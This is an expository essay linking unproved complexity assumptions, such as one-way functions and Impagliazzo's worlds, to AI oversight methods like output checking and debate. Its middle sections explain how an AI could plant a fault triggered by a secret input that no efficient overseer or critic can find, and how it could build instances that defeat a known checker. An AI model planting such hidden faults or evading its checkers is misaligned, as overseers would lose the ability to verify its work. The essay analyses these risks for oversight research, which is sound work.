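# How unproved complexity assumptions bear on methods of AI oversight

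## Hard problems, one-way functions and Impagliazzo's worlds

Computational complexity theory studies how the time, memory or communication needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. It matters for AI oversight because an overseer, meaning a person or trusted program with limited computing power, often has to judge a system that can compute far more. Some methods of oversight work only if certain problems are hard. For example, a company that hides a watermark in its model's text needs the key to stay secret however cleverly someone analyses that text. But hardness can also work against the overseer, since whoever trains a model may be able to plant a backdoor, a secret trigger for bad behaviour, that no feasible search will find. So for each method we want to know which problems must be hard, which must be easy, and whether there is good reason to believe that they are.

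Nobody has proved these assumptions, but they are related. In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo sorted the possible answers into five "worlds", a classification that theorists still use.

### P, NP, coNP, the polynomial hierarchy and PSPACE

Theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time stays below some polynomial in the length n of the input, such as 5n² or n³. Efficient algorithms may make random choices and may err with some tiny probability. Even an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient, and the
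definition concerns how running time grows with n, not how many seconds the algorithm takes on a particular machine.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient algorithm can solve without using randomness. Deciding whether a chain of friendships links two users of a social network is in P, because an algorithm can start from one user and work outwards, friend by friend, until it finds the other or has no new users left to check.

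NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that an efficient algorithm can check. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the example of a boss at Meta who wants 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A program can check a list of 300 names by looking up only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. The general problem, with the size of the group as part of the input, is NP-complete, which means that an efficient algorithm for it would yield efficient algorithms for everything in NP. The same is true of tens of thousands of problems that look nothing like it, such as colouring a map with three colours or satisfying a Boolean formula. The P versus NP question is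 whether such an algorithm exists.

Problems in coNP have short certificates for "no" answers. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) mentions deciding whether a circuit computes the function its designer specified. One input with a wrong output proves the circuit faulty, but a proof that the circuit is right may have to be enormously long. Similarly, one example of a behavior refutes the claim that a model never does it, but a proof of that claim may also have to be enormously long.

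The polynomial hierarchy, PH, consists of problems defined by alternating "there is" and "for every" conditions. For example, circuit minimisation is the problem of deciding whether there is a circuit with at most s gates that, for every input, gives the same output as a given circuit. It is on the second level of the hierarchy because it has one "there is" followed by one "for every". A problem with a third alternating condition would be on the third level, and so on for any fixed number of conditions.

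If P = NP, the whole polynomial hierarchy collapses to P, and circuit minimisation shows why. An efficient algorithm for NP-complete problems could decide whether two circuits ever differ, and therefore whether they always agree. Once that check is efficient, finding a smaller equivalent circuit is an NP problem, so the same algorithm solves it.

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The standard examples involve deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game on an n-by-n board that must end after polynomially many moves. The player can do so if there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on until the player wins. Here the number of alternations between "there is" and "for every" grows with the board. PSPACE contains all the other classes above, and nobody has proved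 that it is larger than P.

### Worst-case and average-case hardness

If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem fails on some inputs. Such an algorithm might still succeed on nearly all the inputs that arise in practice, which would undermine cryptography. As Impagliazzo points out, cryptography requires not only that hard instances exist, but also that someone can generate instances nearly all of which are hard.

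"Nearly all" is meaningful only relative to a distribution over instances. If any distribution were allowed, one could put all the weight on the hardest instance of each size, and average-case hardness would be the same as worst-case hardness. Theorists therefore consider only samplable distributions, those from which some efficient program can draw random instances of any requested size. This restriction seems fair, because any person or process that produces problems in real life also has limited time. NP is then hard on average if, for some problem in NP and some samplable distribution, no efficient algorithm solves most instances.

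Leonid Levin, who founded the theory of average-case complexity, counted a problem as easy on average if some algorithm solves it in time T such that, for some ε > 0, the expectation of T^ε grows at most linearly in the input length n. He did not simply require the expectation of T to be polynomial, because that property can be lost when the running time is squared. Suppose an algorithm takes n steps on almost every input and 2ⁿ steps on a fraction 1/2ⁿ of them. Its expected time is about n + 1, but the expectation of T² is about 2ⁿ, so a follow-up computation that takes quadratically longer has an exponential average running time. Impagliazzo explains the intuition behind Levin's definition: the share of instances that take more than t steps must shrink polynomially as t rises, so somebody who looks for hard instances by random sampling has at most a polynomial advantage over the solver.

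Levin's algorithms never give a wrong answer. Impagliazzo shows that they can equally be described as algorithms that always stop in time but may output "don't know" on a small share of inputs. He contrasts them with heuristic algorithms, which may be wrong on that small share without warning. In 1995 he did not know whether NP could be easy in the heuristic sense without being easy in Levin's sense. An overseer would certainly care which kind of checker was available.

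Impagliazzo and Levin showed that if one particular, somewhat artificial NP problem is easy on uniformly random inputs, then every problem in NP is easy on every samplable distribution (surveyed in Bogdanov and Trevisan, *Average-Case Complexity*, 2006). More elaborate ways of sampling instances therefore have no fundamental advantage over uniform sampling as a source of hard NP problems.

### One-way functions

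A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert on random inputs. More exactly, f is one-way if an efficient algorithm computes f(x) from x and if, for every efficient algorithm A and every constant c,

Pr[ f(A(f(x))) = f(x) ] < 1/nᶜ

for all sufficiently large n. Here x is a random string of n bits, A knows n, and the probability runs over both x and A's coin tosses. A does not have to recover x itself, because any input with the same output counts as a success.

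The usual example is multiplication. A computer can multiply two large primes in a moment, but recovering the primes from their product seems to be very hard. The LessWrong user benwr (2026), in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*, stresses that there are basically no problems that anyone has proved to be both easy to pose and hard to solve. No one has proved that factoring is hard, so someone could still find a fast algorithm for it.

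If P = NP, there are no one-way functions, because finding an x with f(x) = y for a given y is a search for something easy to check (Kabanets and Andrews, 2011, lecture notes, *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds*). Bogdanov and Trevisan show that one-way functions are also impossible under the weaker assumption that NP is easy on average.

Much of cryptography stands or falls with one-way functions. Theorists have proved that they exist if and only if each of the following does:

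- Pseudorandom generators, which are efficient deterministic programs that stretch a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from a truly random one.
- Pseudorandom functions, which have a short secret key and whose values look like independent random strings to anyone who can query the function but lacks the key.
- Private-key encryption of messages longer than the key that the two parties share.
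- Digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check.

Public-key encryption, which lets people who have never met send each other secrets, is not on the list. It requires one-way functions, but nobody knows how to build it from one-way functions alone.

### When no efficient test can tell two sources apart

Goldreich connected one-way functions to a question that overseers face constantly, namely whether one can tell two sources of data apart by looking at what comes out of them. Let Xₙ and Yₙ be random strings from two sources, for each size n. The sources are statistically far apart if for some constant c

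Σ | Pr[Xₙ = s] − Pr[Yₙ = s] | > 1/nᶜ

for all large n, where the sum runs over all strings s. They are computationally indistinguishable if for every efficient test A and every constant c

| Pr[A(Xₙ) = 1] − Pr[A(Yₙ) = 1] | < 1/nᶜ

for all large n. In Goldreich (1990), *A Note on Computational Indistinguishability*, he proved that samplable pairs with both properties exist exactly when pseudorandom generators exist, and so exactly when one-way functions do.

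The word "samplable" matters here. Goldreich and Hugo Krawczyk had already used a counting argument to show, without any assumptions, that no efficient test can tell apart certain pairs of very different distributions. But no efficient program generates those distributions, so they would never arise in practice.

One direction of the theorem is easy. A pseudorandom generator that stretches n bits to n + 1 has only 2ⁿ seeds, so its outputs cover at most half of the 2ⁿ⁺¹ possible strings, and a truly random string falls outside them at least half the time. The two sources are therefore far apart, and an observer with unlimited time could distinguish them by trying every seed, but by the definition of a pseudorandom generator, no efficient test can.

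The converse starts with two samplable sources, X and Y, that are far apart but indistinguishable. A third source, F, tosses a coin and outputs 0 followed by a sample from X on heads, or 1 followed by a sample from Y on tails. The source D is the same except that its leading bit is a fresh coin toss, independent of the sample. Goldreich draws many independent samples instead of one, which makes X and Y so different that an observer with unlimited time can nearly always tell which source a sample came from.

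The leading bit adds almost no randomness in F, because the sample almost determines it, but adds a full bit of randomness in D. No efficient test can distinguish F from D, because such a test would also distinguish X from Y. F therefore looks more random than it is. Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby called this property false entropy, and they had shown how to turn it into a pseudorandom generator by hashing.

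Suppose one program generates the behaviour of a sound model, another generates the behaviour of a corrupted one, and the two behaviours differ enough to matter. If one-way functions exist, there are such pairs of programs that no efficient test can tell apart. If one-way functions do not exist, every such pair has an efficient test that tells the two apart. However, the theorem does not provide a single test for all pairs, and it guarantees only that each test works for infinitely many sizes n, not necessarily for all of them.

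### Gauss and Grouse in five worlds

Impagliazzo wrote his essay to promote interest in average-case complexity (he admits it is "basically a propaganda piece"), and he opens it with the five worlds. He deliberately simplifies by assuming that if an algorithm exists, the world's inhabitants know it. He also ignores whether an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps would be useful, and the possibility that problems are easy at some sizes and hard at others.

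Impagliazzo distinguishes the worlds with a story. In the well-known anecdote, a teacher tells the class to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, and the young Gauss does it at once. In Impagliazzo's sequel, the teacher, Professor Grouse, becomes obsessed with revenge. He wants to humiliate Gauss with a problem that Gauss cannot solve, but he must be able to present the answer to the class afterwards.

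Algorithmica is the world where P = NP, or where something close enough holds, such as efficient randomised algorithms for all of NP. Grouse cannot stump Gauss there, because he needs a problem whose solution the class can verify, and Gauss can find any solution the class can verify. Computers could prove any theorem in time roughly proportional to the length of its proof. Given enough examples of an expert's work, they could find the simplest program that reproduces it. But anyone could also break any code, so identifying a person at a distance would require physical measurements and tamper-proof channels.

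In Heuristica, NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average for every samplable distribution. Hard instances exist, but finding them is itself hard. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss more than a day to solve, and a year to find one that takes him more than a month.

Impagliazzo gives two reasons to doubt that this would amount to Algorithmica in practice. One is that the time needed to solve a problem may depend on the time spent thinking it up. Suppose a problem takes twice as long to solve as to pose, and each solution suggests the next problem. If the first problem takes time T to pose, it takes 2T to solve, so the second problem has taken 3T to reach and takes 6T to solve. The total time triples with every round, so the work soon becomes infeasible.

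The other reason is circuit minimisation. In Heuristica an algorithm can check most circuits against their specifications, but the designer wants the smallest circuits that do the job, and those may be the rare cases on which the checker fails. Researchers could not assume that if NP problems are easy on average, problems at the higher levels of the polynomial hierarchy are too. Impagliazzo called the question of whether this holds a central problem of the field.

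Computational Complexity's *rethinking hueristica* (2024) argues that we do not live in Heuristica, even though software now solves many NP-complete problems in practice, because cryptography needs problems that are hard on average. Impagliazzo's definition does not cover problems being easy just as they arise in practice. Fortnow calls the world this leads to Optiland, and in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) he describes it as having the benefits of P = NP without the loss of cryptography. His claim is about practice and is compatible with Minicrypt or Cryptomania.

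Impagliazzo considers Pessiland the worst of the five worlds. NP is hard on average there, but one-way functions do not exist. Grouse can easily produce problems that Gauss cannot solve, but he cannot humiliate Gauss with them because he cannot solve them either. It would not help Grouse to use a program that turns random bits into a problem together with its solution. The map from the random bits to the problem would be easy to compute, and in Pessiland everything easy to compute is easy to invert. Gauss could work back from the problem to random bits that produce it, run Grouse's program on them and read off the solution.

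The hard problems of Pessiland are therefore useless for keeping secrets, because nobody knows the answers and so a legitimate user has no advantage over an eavesdropper. *Quantum Pessiland* (2026) notes that almost all classical cryptography implies one-way functions, so essentially none of it exists there. Quantum cryptography might, since some of it may need only weaker assumptions. Without one-way functions, an efficient learner can also watch the inputs and outputs of an unknown algorithm, on any samplable distribution, and learn to predict its behaviour. This would be useful to someone trying to anticipate what an AI system will do.

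In Minicrypt, one-way functions exist but public-key cryptography does not. Grouse can finally set a problem that he can answer and Gauss cannot. He picks a random x, computes y = f(x) for a one-way function f, and asks the class for any input that f sends to y. People can also sign messages, identify themselves over a network, and prove that they know a secret without revealing it. Two people who share a short key can talk privately from then on, but two strangers cannot agree on a key if everything they say to each other is public.

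In Cryptomania, Grouse and his pet student can talk in front of the whole class and still settle on a problem that both of them can answer and Gauss cannot. With the tools behind the known public-key schemes, a group can also compute almost any joint function of its members' secrets, such as an election result, without anyone revealing a secret.

Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was the closest of the five worlds to the real one, but he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". All the public-key schemes then thought secure relied on the difficulty of factoring or of a related problem, discrete logarithms, and he saw no theoretical reason why either should be hard. Cryptographers have since found other problems to base these schemes on, most importantly learning with errors, which involves solving linear equations that contain small random errors, but they have not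 proved that this problem is hard either.

### A sixth world, with obfuscation

Later cryptographers added a world beyond Cryptomania, often called Obfustopia, where programs can be scrambled. An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient randomised procedure O that rewrites a program C as a program O(C) with the same behaviour. It is secure if, for any two programs C₀ and C₁ that have the same size and behave identically on every input, O(C₀) and O(C₁) are computationally indistinguishable. Someone who has the scrambled code can run it and inspect every line but still cannot tell which of the two programs it came from.

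This guarantee is the best possible, even though it doesn't specify any particular secret that the scrambling will protect. If some other method could hide a fact about C, then applying that method first and O afterwards would also hide it. The result is indistinguishable from O applied directly to C (padded to the right size), so O alone must hide the fact too.

Algorithmica also has indistinguishability obfuscation. If P = NP, one can replace any program with the alphabetically first program of the same size that behaves the same way. Equivalent programs of the same size then become identical text, so they cannot be distinguished. This does not produce one-way functions or secret keys, so the sixth world, Obfustopia, is defined as having both obfuscation and one-way functions. Cryptographers can use the two together to build public-key encryption and nearly everything else they have wanted,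 which places Obfustopia inside Cryptomania. An overseer in Obfustopia might have a model's complete code and learn little more from it than from running the model.

### No world excluded

Known theorems link the worlds in a chain. Obfuscation and one-way functions together imply public-key encryption, which in turn implies one-way functions. One-way functions imply that NP is hard on average, which implies P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved or disproved the converse of any of these implications, and the real world could be any of the six.

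Impagliazzo described what it would take to establish which of his five worlds we live in. An efficient algorithm for one NP-complete problem would put us in Algorithmica. Showing that we live in Heuristica would require an algorithm for one of the complete average-case problems and a proof that NP is hard in the worst case. Pessiland would require a proof that some NP problem is hard on average and a way to invert a function of Levin's that is one-way if any function is. Cryptomania would require a security proof for a single key-agreement protocol. Minicrypt looks the hardest to establish, because one would have to prove some function one-way and also show how to break every possible key-agreement protocol. Impagliazzo could not see how to start on the second task.

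Impagliazzo set a modest standard for calling a world possible. Its description had to be true when all computers are given some oracle, an imaginary extra device. Proof techniques that work whatever oracle is added cannot rule out such a world, but the oracle is not evidence that we live in it. He hoped someone would rule out a few of the worlds, "preferably the pestilent Pessiland".

The main approach to ruling out Heuristica and Pessiland is to study problems about compression, such as whether a given string has a short program that prints it quickly. *Towards P≠NP from Extended Frege lower bounds* (2023) suggests that showing these worlds collapse into others would also establish a new and surprising link between proof length and circuit size. In October 2026, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira still wrote in their survey *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that "we do not yet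 know which computational world we inhabit".

P versus NP remains open in December 2026. During the autumn, AI systems settled many related questions and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for computations that only add and multiply. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that his field had regarded that problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. By the next day he felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off, as Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. Fortnow disagrees, and told his readers on 3 December not to expect an AI to settle it soon.

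A proof that P = NP might change less than one would expect. Nicky Mouha, a cryptographer whom Basu and Sabin interviewed, points out that it would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice, because the algorithm could be too slow to use. A proof that P ≠ NP would rule out only Algorithmica, provided that it also covered randomised algorithms. Heuristica and Pessiland would remain possible, and neither has one-way functions with which to hide a watermark key.

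## Checking an AI's answers when finding them is hard

An overseer who could not do an AI system's work may still be able to check it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example of a language model that writes an entire codebase. People will miss many of the subtle bugs, but if a second model points out a possible bug, a person can confirm it far more easily than they could have found it. Leike's general principle is that evaluation is easier than generation. Jason Wei gives two more examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). A sudoku is slow to solve but trivial to check, and a website like Instagram takes engineers years to build, though a person can quickly see whether it works.

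The website is a weaker example than the sudoku because a completed sudoku can be quickly checked against the rules, but a quick look at a website will not reveal whether it leaks passwords. To rely on checking, the overseer needs an efficient test that takes a task and a proposed answer and accepts all the good answers and no bad ones. If the test also accepts some bad answers, an AI that has learned to pass it may produce those.

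Suppose an AI writes the control program for a hospital's infusion pump. The program reads 100 bits describing the patient and the pump, and sets a flow rate. Doctors have written a rule that determines which rates are safe for which readings. Testing the program on one input takes a moment, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, and at a billion tests per second it would take about 40 trillion years to try them all. "This program is unsafe on some input" is an NP claim, but "this program is safe on every input" is a coNP claim, and the rule alone does not give the overseer an efficient way to check it. (For neural networks, the search for a bad input is NP-complete too.)

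### What P = NP would give the overseer

If P = NP, the overseer could efficiently answer any question of the form "Is there an unsafe input that begins with these bits?" The overseer would first ask this without fixing any bits. If the answer is no, the program is safe on every input.

If the answer is yes, the overseer asks whether any unsafe input begins with 0. If so, the first bit can be 0, and otherwise it must be 1. The overseer then settles the remaining bits one at a time in the same way. After 100 questions the overseer has a complete unsafe input and can run the program on it to confirm the fault. This method, called search by decision, turns any algorithm that decides whether a solution exists into one that finds a solution.

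The overseer could also find the worst input. Suppose the doctors' rule measures each overdose on a scale from 0 to about a million. The overseer asks whether any input causes an overdose of at least 500,000, then keeps halving the remaining range. After about 20 questions, the overseer knows the size of the largest overdose, and after another 100, an input that causes it. Impagliazzo notes that approximate counting belongs to the polynomial hierarchy, so if P = NP the overseer could estimate how many inputs are unsafe.

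The overseer might not need the AI. As with circuit minimisation, the overseer could search one bit at a time for a program that is safe on every input. Impagliazzo imagines programming languages in which people specify only what properties the output should have, and the compiler finds it. Logic-programming languages such as Prolog were an attempt at this, and he says it would work in Algorithmica.

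### When the AI sets the problem

In oversight, the AI plays Professor Grouse and the overseer plays Gauss: the AI hands over a program, and the overseer has to find any unsafe input. Impagliazzo does not discuss AI oversight, so the conclusions for each world are inferences from his definitions. They depend on the assumptions that the AI produces its programs by some efficient process and that the overseer can use polynomially more time than the AI.

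In Algorithmica the AI cannot hide a fault, since the overseer can find any unsafe input.

In Heuristica, the overseer cannot check some programs, but the AI cannot easily find them, because the programs it writes come from a samplable distribution. However, the AI's computing time has to include its training. A training run lasting months could have found a few very hard programs and stored them in the model's weights, even if the model takes only seconds to print one.

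In Pessiland the AI can easily write programs that the overseer cannot check, but, like Grouse, it cannot also know the solutions, which here are the inputs that make the programs fail. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam (2020) prove in *Average-case Complexity Through the Lens of Interactive Puzzles* that if NP is hard on average at all large sizes and there are no one-way functions, then there is a hard-on-average search problem whose instances all have solutions. The AI could still use such a problem to write a program that certainly fails on some input, although neither the AI nor the overseer could find that input. The fault would be almost useless for sabotage. It would also be unlikely to cause an accident, because if ordinary use often triggered it, the overseer could find it by simulating ordinary use.

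In Minicrypt and Cryptomania, the AI can plant a fault that only it knows how to trigger. It picks a random x and computes y = f(x) with a one-way function f, as Grouse did, then writes a program that is safe unless f(input) = y. The overseer can read the whole program and still not find x.

Such a line would make an overseer suspicious, but it might be harmless. Suppose the AI replaces f with a pseudorandom generator G, which doubles the length of its input. If y = G(x) for some x, the program has a trigger. If y is a truly random string, G almost certainly never outputs it, and the program is safe on every input. No efficient test can tell which kind of y the program contains, so an overseer who wants to reject the dangerous program has to reject the safe one too.

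### Finding instances that defeat a given checker

The argument about Heuristica needs a qualification. In *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case...*, Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007) proved a result about satisfiability (SAT), the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a Boolean formula's variables makes the formula true. Given the code of any efficient algorithm that fails to solve SAT, one can efficiently produce at most three formulas, at least one of which the algorithm gets wrong. This works for infinitely many input lengths.

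The proof uses the algorithm, B, to find B's own mistakes. Gutfreund and colleagues use B to build a program S that does search by decision. Whenever B accepts a formula as satisfiable, S looks for a satisfying assignment one variable at a time. If B accepts a formula but rejects both formulas obtained by setting the next variable to true or to false, B must be wrong about at least one of the three.

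Now consider the statement "there is a satisfiable formula of length n for which S finds no satisfying assignment". If P ≠ NP, it is true for infinitely many n. It is also an NP statement, because such a formula and an assignment that satisfies it are enough to prove it. One can therefore rewrite it as a SAT formula Φ and run S on Φ. There are three possible results:

- B rejects Φ. Since Φ is satisfiable, B is wrong about it.
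- S runs into a contradiction among B's answers, which yields three formulas with at least one mistake.
- S finds an assignment that satisfies Φ. This assignment describes a satisfiable formula on which S fails. Running S on that formula must then give one of the first two results.

Unless P = NP, an AI that knows the overseer's checking algorithm can look for problems that the algorithm may get wrong. Vereshchagin's *Improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper* (2011) raised the share of these problems that the algorithm must get wrong from about a sixth to about a third.

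This is consistent with the definition of Heuristica, in which every samplable distribution has an algorithm that does well on it, but the algorithm may depend on the distribution. Gutfreund and colleagues show that every algorithm has a samplable distribution on which it does badly. Their theorem rules out a world they call Super-Heuristica, in which NP is hard in the worst case but a single algorithm does well on all samplable distributions. An overseer in Heuristica would therefore have to keep adapting the checker to the AI, and would do well not to let the AI see the checker beforehand.

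The three formulas come without solutions, so this method would not tell the AI how to trigger the faults it plants. Assuming only that P ≠ NP, *Hard instances for satisfiability and quasi-one-way functions* (Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan, 2009) constructs a procedure, called a "dreambreaker", that also provides a solution. Given any efficient algorithm for SAT, it outputs, for infinitely many lengths, a formula that the algorithm reports to be unsatisfiable and an assignment that satisfies it. An AI could use a dreambreaker to write a pump program that fails exactly on the inputs that satisfy the formula. The AI would know an input that makes the program fail, but the checker would report that there is none.

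Bogdanov and colleagues also showed that one can produce hard problems for an algorithm without knowing the algorithm. If NP has no efficient randomised algorithms, then for any polynomial time limit there is a sampler that produces problems too hard for every algorithm that keeps to the limit, along with their solutions. The sampler takes longer than the limit. In their version of the story, Grouse spends more time devising a problem than Gauss will spend solving it, and Gauss still has time to check the answer Grouse presents.

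That result is uncomfortable for oversight, because the AI will often have more computing power than the overseer. Heuristica and Pessiland protect an overseer who has more computing power than the AI. But in every world except Algorithmica, an AI whose computing power exceeds the overseer's by a large enough polynomial factor can plant faults that it knows how to trigger. It is unclear how much this would matter in practice, because the theorems guarantee hard formulas at infinitely many sizes but not at every size. The formulas also encode the running of the checking algorithms themselves, so they may be enormous and look nothing like a normal program.

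### Somebody has to specify the test

Even in Algorithmica, the overseer needs a test for whether an answer is good. Doctors can write down which flow rates are safe for the pump, but nobody can write down a comparable rule for whether an economic policy is wise or a plan for aligning AI would work.

Impagliazzo suggests that in Algorithmica a computer could learn such a test from examples, such as papers that a leading theory conference would accept. But the test would copy the referees' mistakes, and a search for the highest-scoring paper could well find one that exploits them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raises a similar worry about training in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), writing that there is probably no reward function one could implement that people would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimise as hard as possible. If P = NP, a flawed test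 would be more dangerous, because the answers that exploit it would be easier to find.

### How much communication agreement takes

People also have to convey to the AI what they want. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) gives lower bounds on how many bits this takes. These bounds hold even for participants with unlimited computing power, so they apply in all of Impagliazzo's worlds.

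In the model there are N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives. Each objective f assigns a score between 0 and 1 to every state of its task, and each task has finitely many states. The agents start with their own prior probabilities over the states and with some private information. They exchange messages, such as their current estimates of a score, and update as perfect Bayesians. They have reached agreement when, for every objective f and every two agents i and k,

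Pr( | Eᵢ[f] − Eₖ[f] | ≤ ε ) > 1 − δ

where Eᵢ[f] is the score that agent i expects, given everything it has learned. Nayebi assumes that all the agents are honest and that no message gets garbled. Even so, there are objectives and priors for which every possible protocol needs at least on the order of

M N² log(1/ε)

bits. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it.

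Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable. The formula supports this only if there are an enormous number of values, for example a separate objective for every state of the world. A thousand objectives would require a thousand times the resources of one, which an AI developer might well have.

The number of states could be a bigger problem. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, recalls a result of Scott Aaronson's that two agents with the same prior need only about 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are. But we cannot expect an AI to start with the same prior as every person it works with. For agents with different priors, Nayebi proves a stronger bound of

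M N² ( Dν + log(1/ε) )

bits, where D is the number of states in the smallest task and ν measures how far apart the priors are. If it takes 100 bits to describe a state, D can be 2¹⁰⁰. This bound does not cover all protocols, though. It assumes that each bit of a message shifts the relative likelihood of any two states by at most a constant factor, and that the agents first construct a common prior in a particular way.

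Nayebi recommends agreeing on fewer things. People could settle on a small set of values that nearly everyone accepts, such as that an AI should let humans correct it or shut it down. This reduces M but not D, so Nayebi also advises concentrating on the states that matter most for safety. Someone would then have to decide which states those are, and could easily leave out rare dangers.

### Is verification easier than generation in practice?

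Alignment researchers disagree about how far an overseer can rely on checking. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that humans could verify an AI's contributions to alignment research. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argued that this is probably wrong, because checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field of research and development.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that this intuition comes from NP problems, whose solutions are by definition easy to verify. His counterexample is halting. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts.

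Christiano replied in the comments that an overseer does not have to accept every program that halts. If the AI offers one that halts only if the axioms of arithmetic are contradictory, the overseer can reject it and ask for one that obviously halts. He based his own intuition on everyday experience, where reviewing a paper is easier than writing one and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it.

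Wentworth answered that reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors. If missing one carried the death penalty, he argued, almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper. Christiano replied that if including an error carried the same penalty, nobody would be competent to write one. Wentworth thinks verification becomes hard when an adversary may be looking for ways to fool the verifier, and he considers writing secure software easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure.

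Christiano agreed about arbitrary software, but argued that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful probability of catching a fault, and that other AI systems can search for faults. Once someone points out a security hole, it is usually easy to confirm, if necessary by carrying out the attack. He asked for examples of vulnerabilities that are hard to recognise even after an explanation. Wentworth suggested looking at contests for deliberately obscure code, and added that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common. Christiano had looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

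This is good evidence that people can confirm faults, but it doesn't show that a second AI will find them. If one-way functions exist, no efficient critic can find the input that triggers the pump program's hidden fault, even though anyone given that input can confirm the fault. The overseer can still follow Christiano's advice and send back any program that isn't obviously safe. That works if the AI can do the job with programs simple enough to pass, though it rules out useful programs that are safe but too complicated to check.

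Wentworth returned to the disagreement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), where he guesses that it explains much of the difference between their views on AI, because people can safely delegate all sorts of work if checking is generally easy. The replies include a narrower version of his objection. If people's survival depends on a system having even one property that is hard to verify, they cannot safely outsource the system's alignment, however easy everything else is to check.

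One commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* likened the claim that a plan contains no hidden message to a coNP claim, which a critic can refute by finding the message. The commenter considered judging whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy for taking over the world to be more like a PSPACE problem, because the answer depends on how people could respond, what the AI could do next, and so on. A single criticism cannot settle that question, but a debate between two AIs might.

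## Debate between AIs with unlimited computing power

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AIs to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, see a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to some limit, and the judge picks as the winner the one that said the most true and useful things. After training on many such games, the AIs could answer questions without a debate each time.

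Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. She can't switch to Hawaii, because abandoning an argument counts as losing it. The debate therefore follows only one of a huge number of possible lines of argument, which keeps it short. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show where this is true.

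### A debate about a formula

To find out what debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an efficient algorithm and give the debaters unlimited computing power. Suppose Alice claims that this formula is true:

∃a ∀b ∃c : (a or b) and (b or c) and not (b and c)

The statement is true exactly when there is a value of a such that, for every value of b, there is a value of c that makes all three conditions hold. Alice chooses values for the "there is" variables and Bob for the "for every" variables, so Alice chooses a, then Bob chooses b, then Alice chooses c.

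Alice starts by making a true. Bob makes b false, and Alice replies by making c true. The judge substitutes the three values, sees that all the conditions hold, and declares Alice the winner. Bob could have made b true instead, but then Alice would have made c false and won anyway. If Alice had started by making a false, Bob could have broken the first condition by making b false.

If Alice instead has to choose c before Bob chooses b, the formula begins ∃a ∃c ∀b. Bob can then give b the same value as c, which breaks either the second condition or the third. The new formula is false, and Bob wins however well Alice plays.

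The judge's work is just as easy for much longer formulas. With 300 variables, the game could go 2³⁰⁰ different ways, but the judge sees only one and substitutes one set of values. The result is informative only because both sides play as well as possible; the judge would learn very little from seeing Alice beat a weak opponent.

### Why long debates reach PSPACE

Deciding whether such formulas are true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem, so an efficient program can translate any problem in PSPACE into such a formula. Irving and colleagues conclude that, for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer when the debaters play optimally, using polynomially many statements.

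A debate between two AIs can let a judge check a computation that is too long for the judge to run. Suppose one AI, Alice, claims that a program that uses little memory will print "yes" after 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Alice writes down what the program's memory will contain at the halfway point. If her claim is false, at least one half of the computation must contain an error, and the other AI, Bob, picks that half. Alice then gives the memory contents at the midpoint of that half, Bob picks a quarter, and so on. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

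This works for every problem in PSPACE because a polynomial amount of memory fits into a statement of polynomial length. A program with that much memory has at most exponentially many possible states, so it must either finish within exponentially many steps or repeat itself forever. Polynomially many halvings are therefore enough to narrow the run down to a single step.

Debates of this kind cannot decide problems outside PSPACE, because a program could determine the winner by trying every line of play in turn, remembering only the current one.

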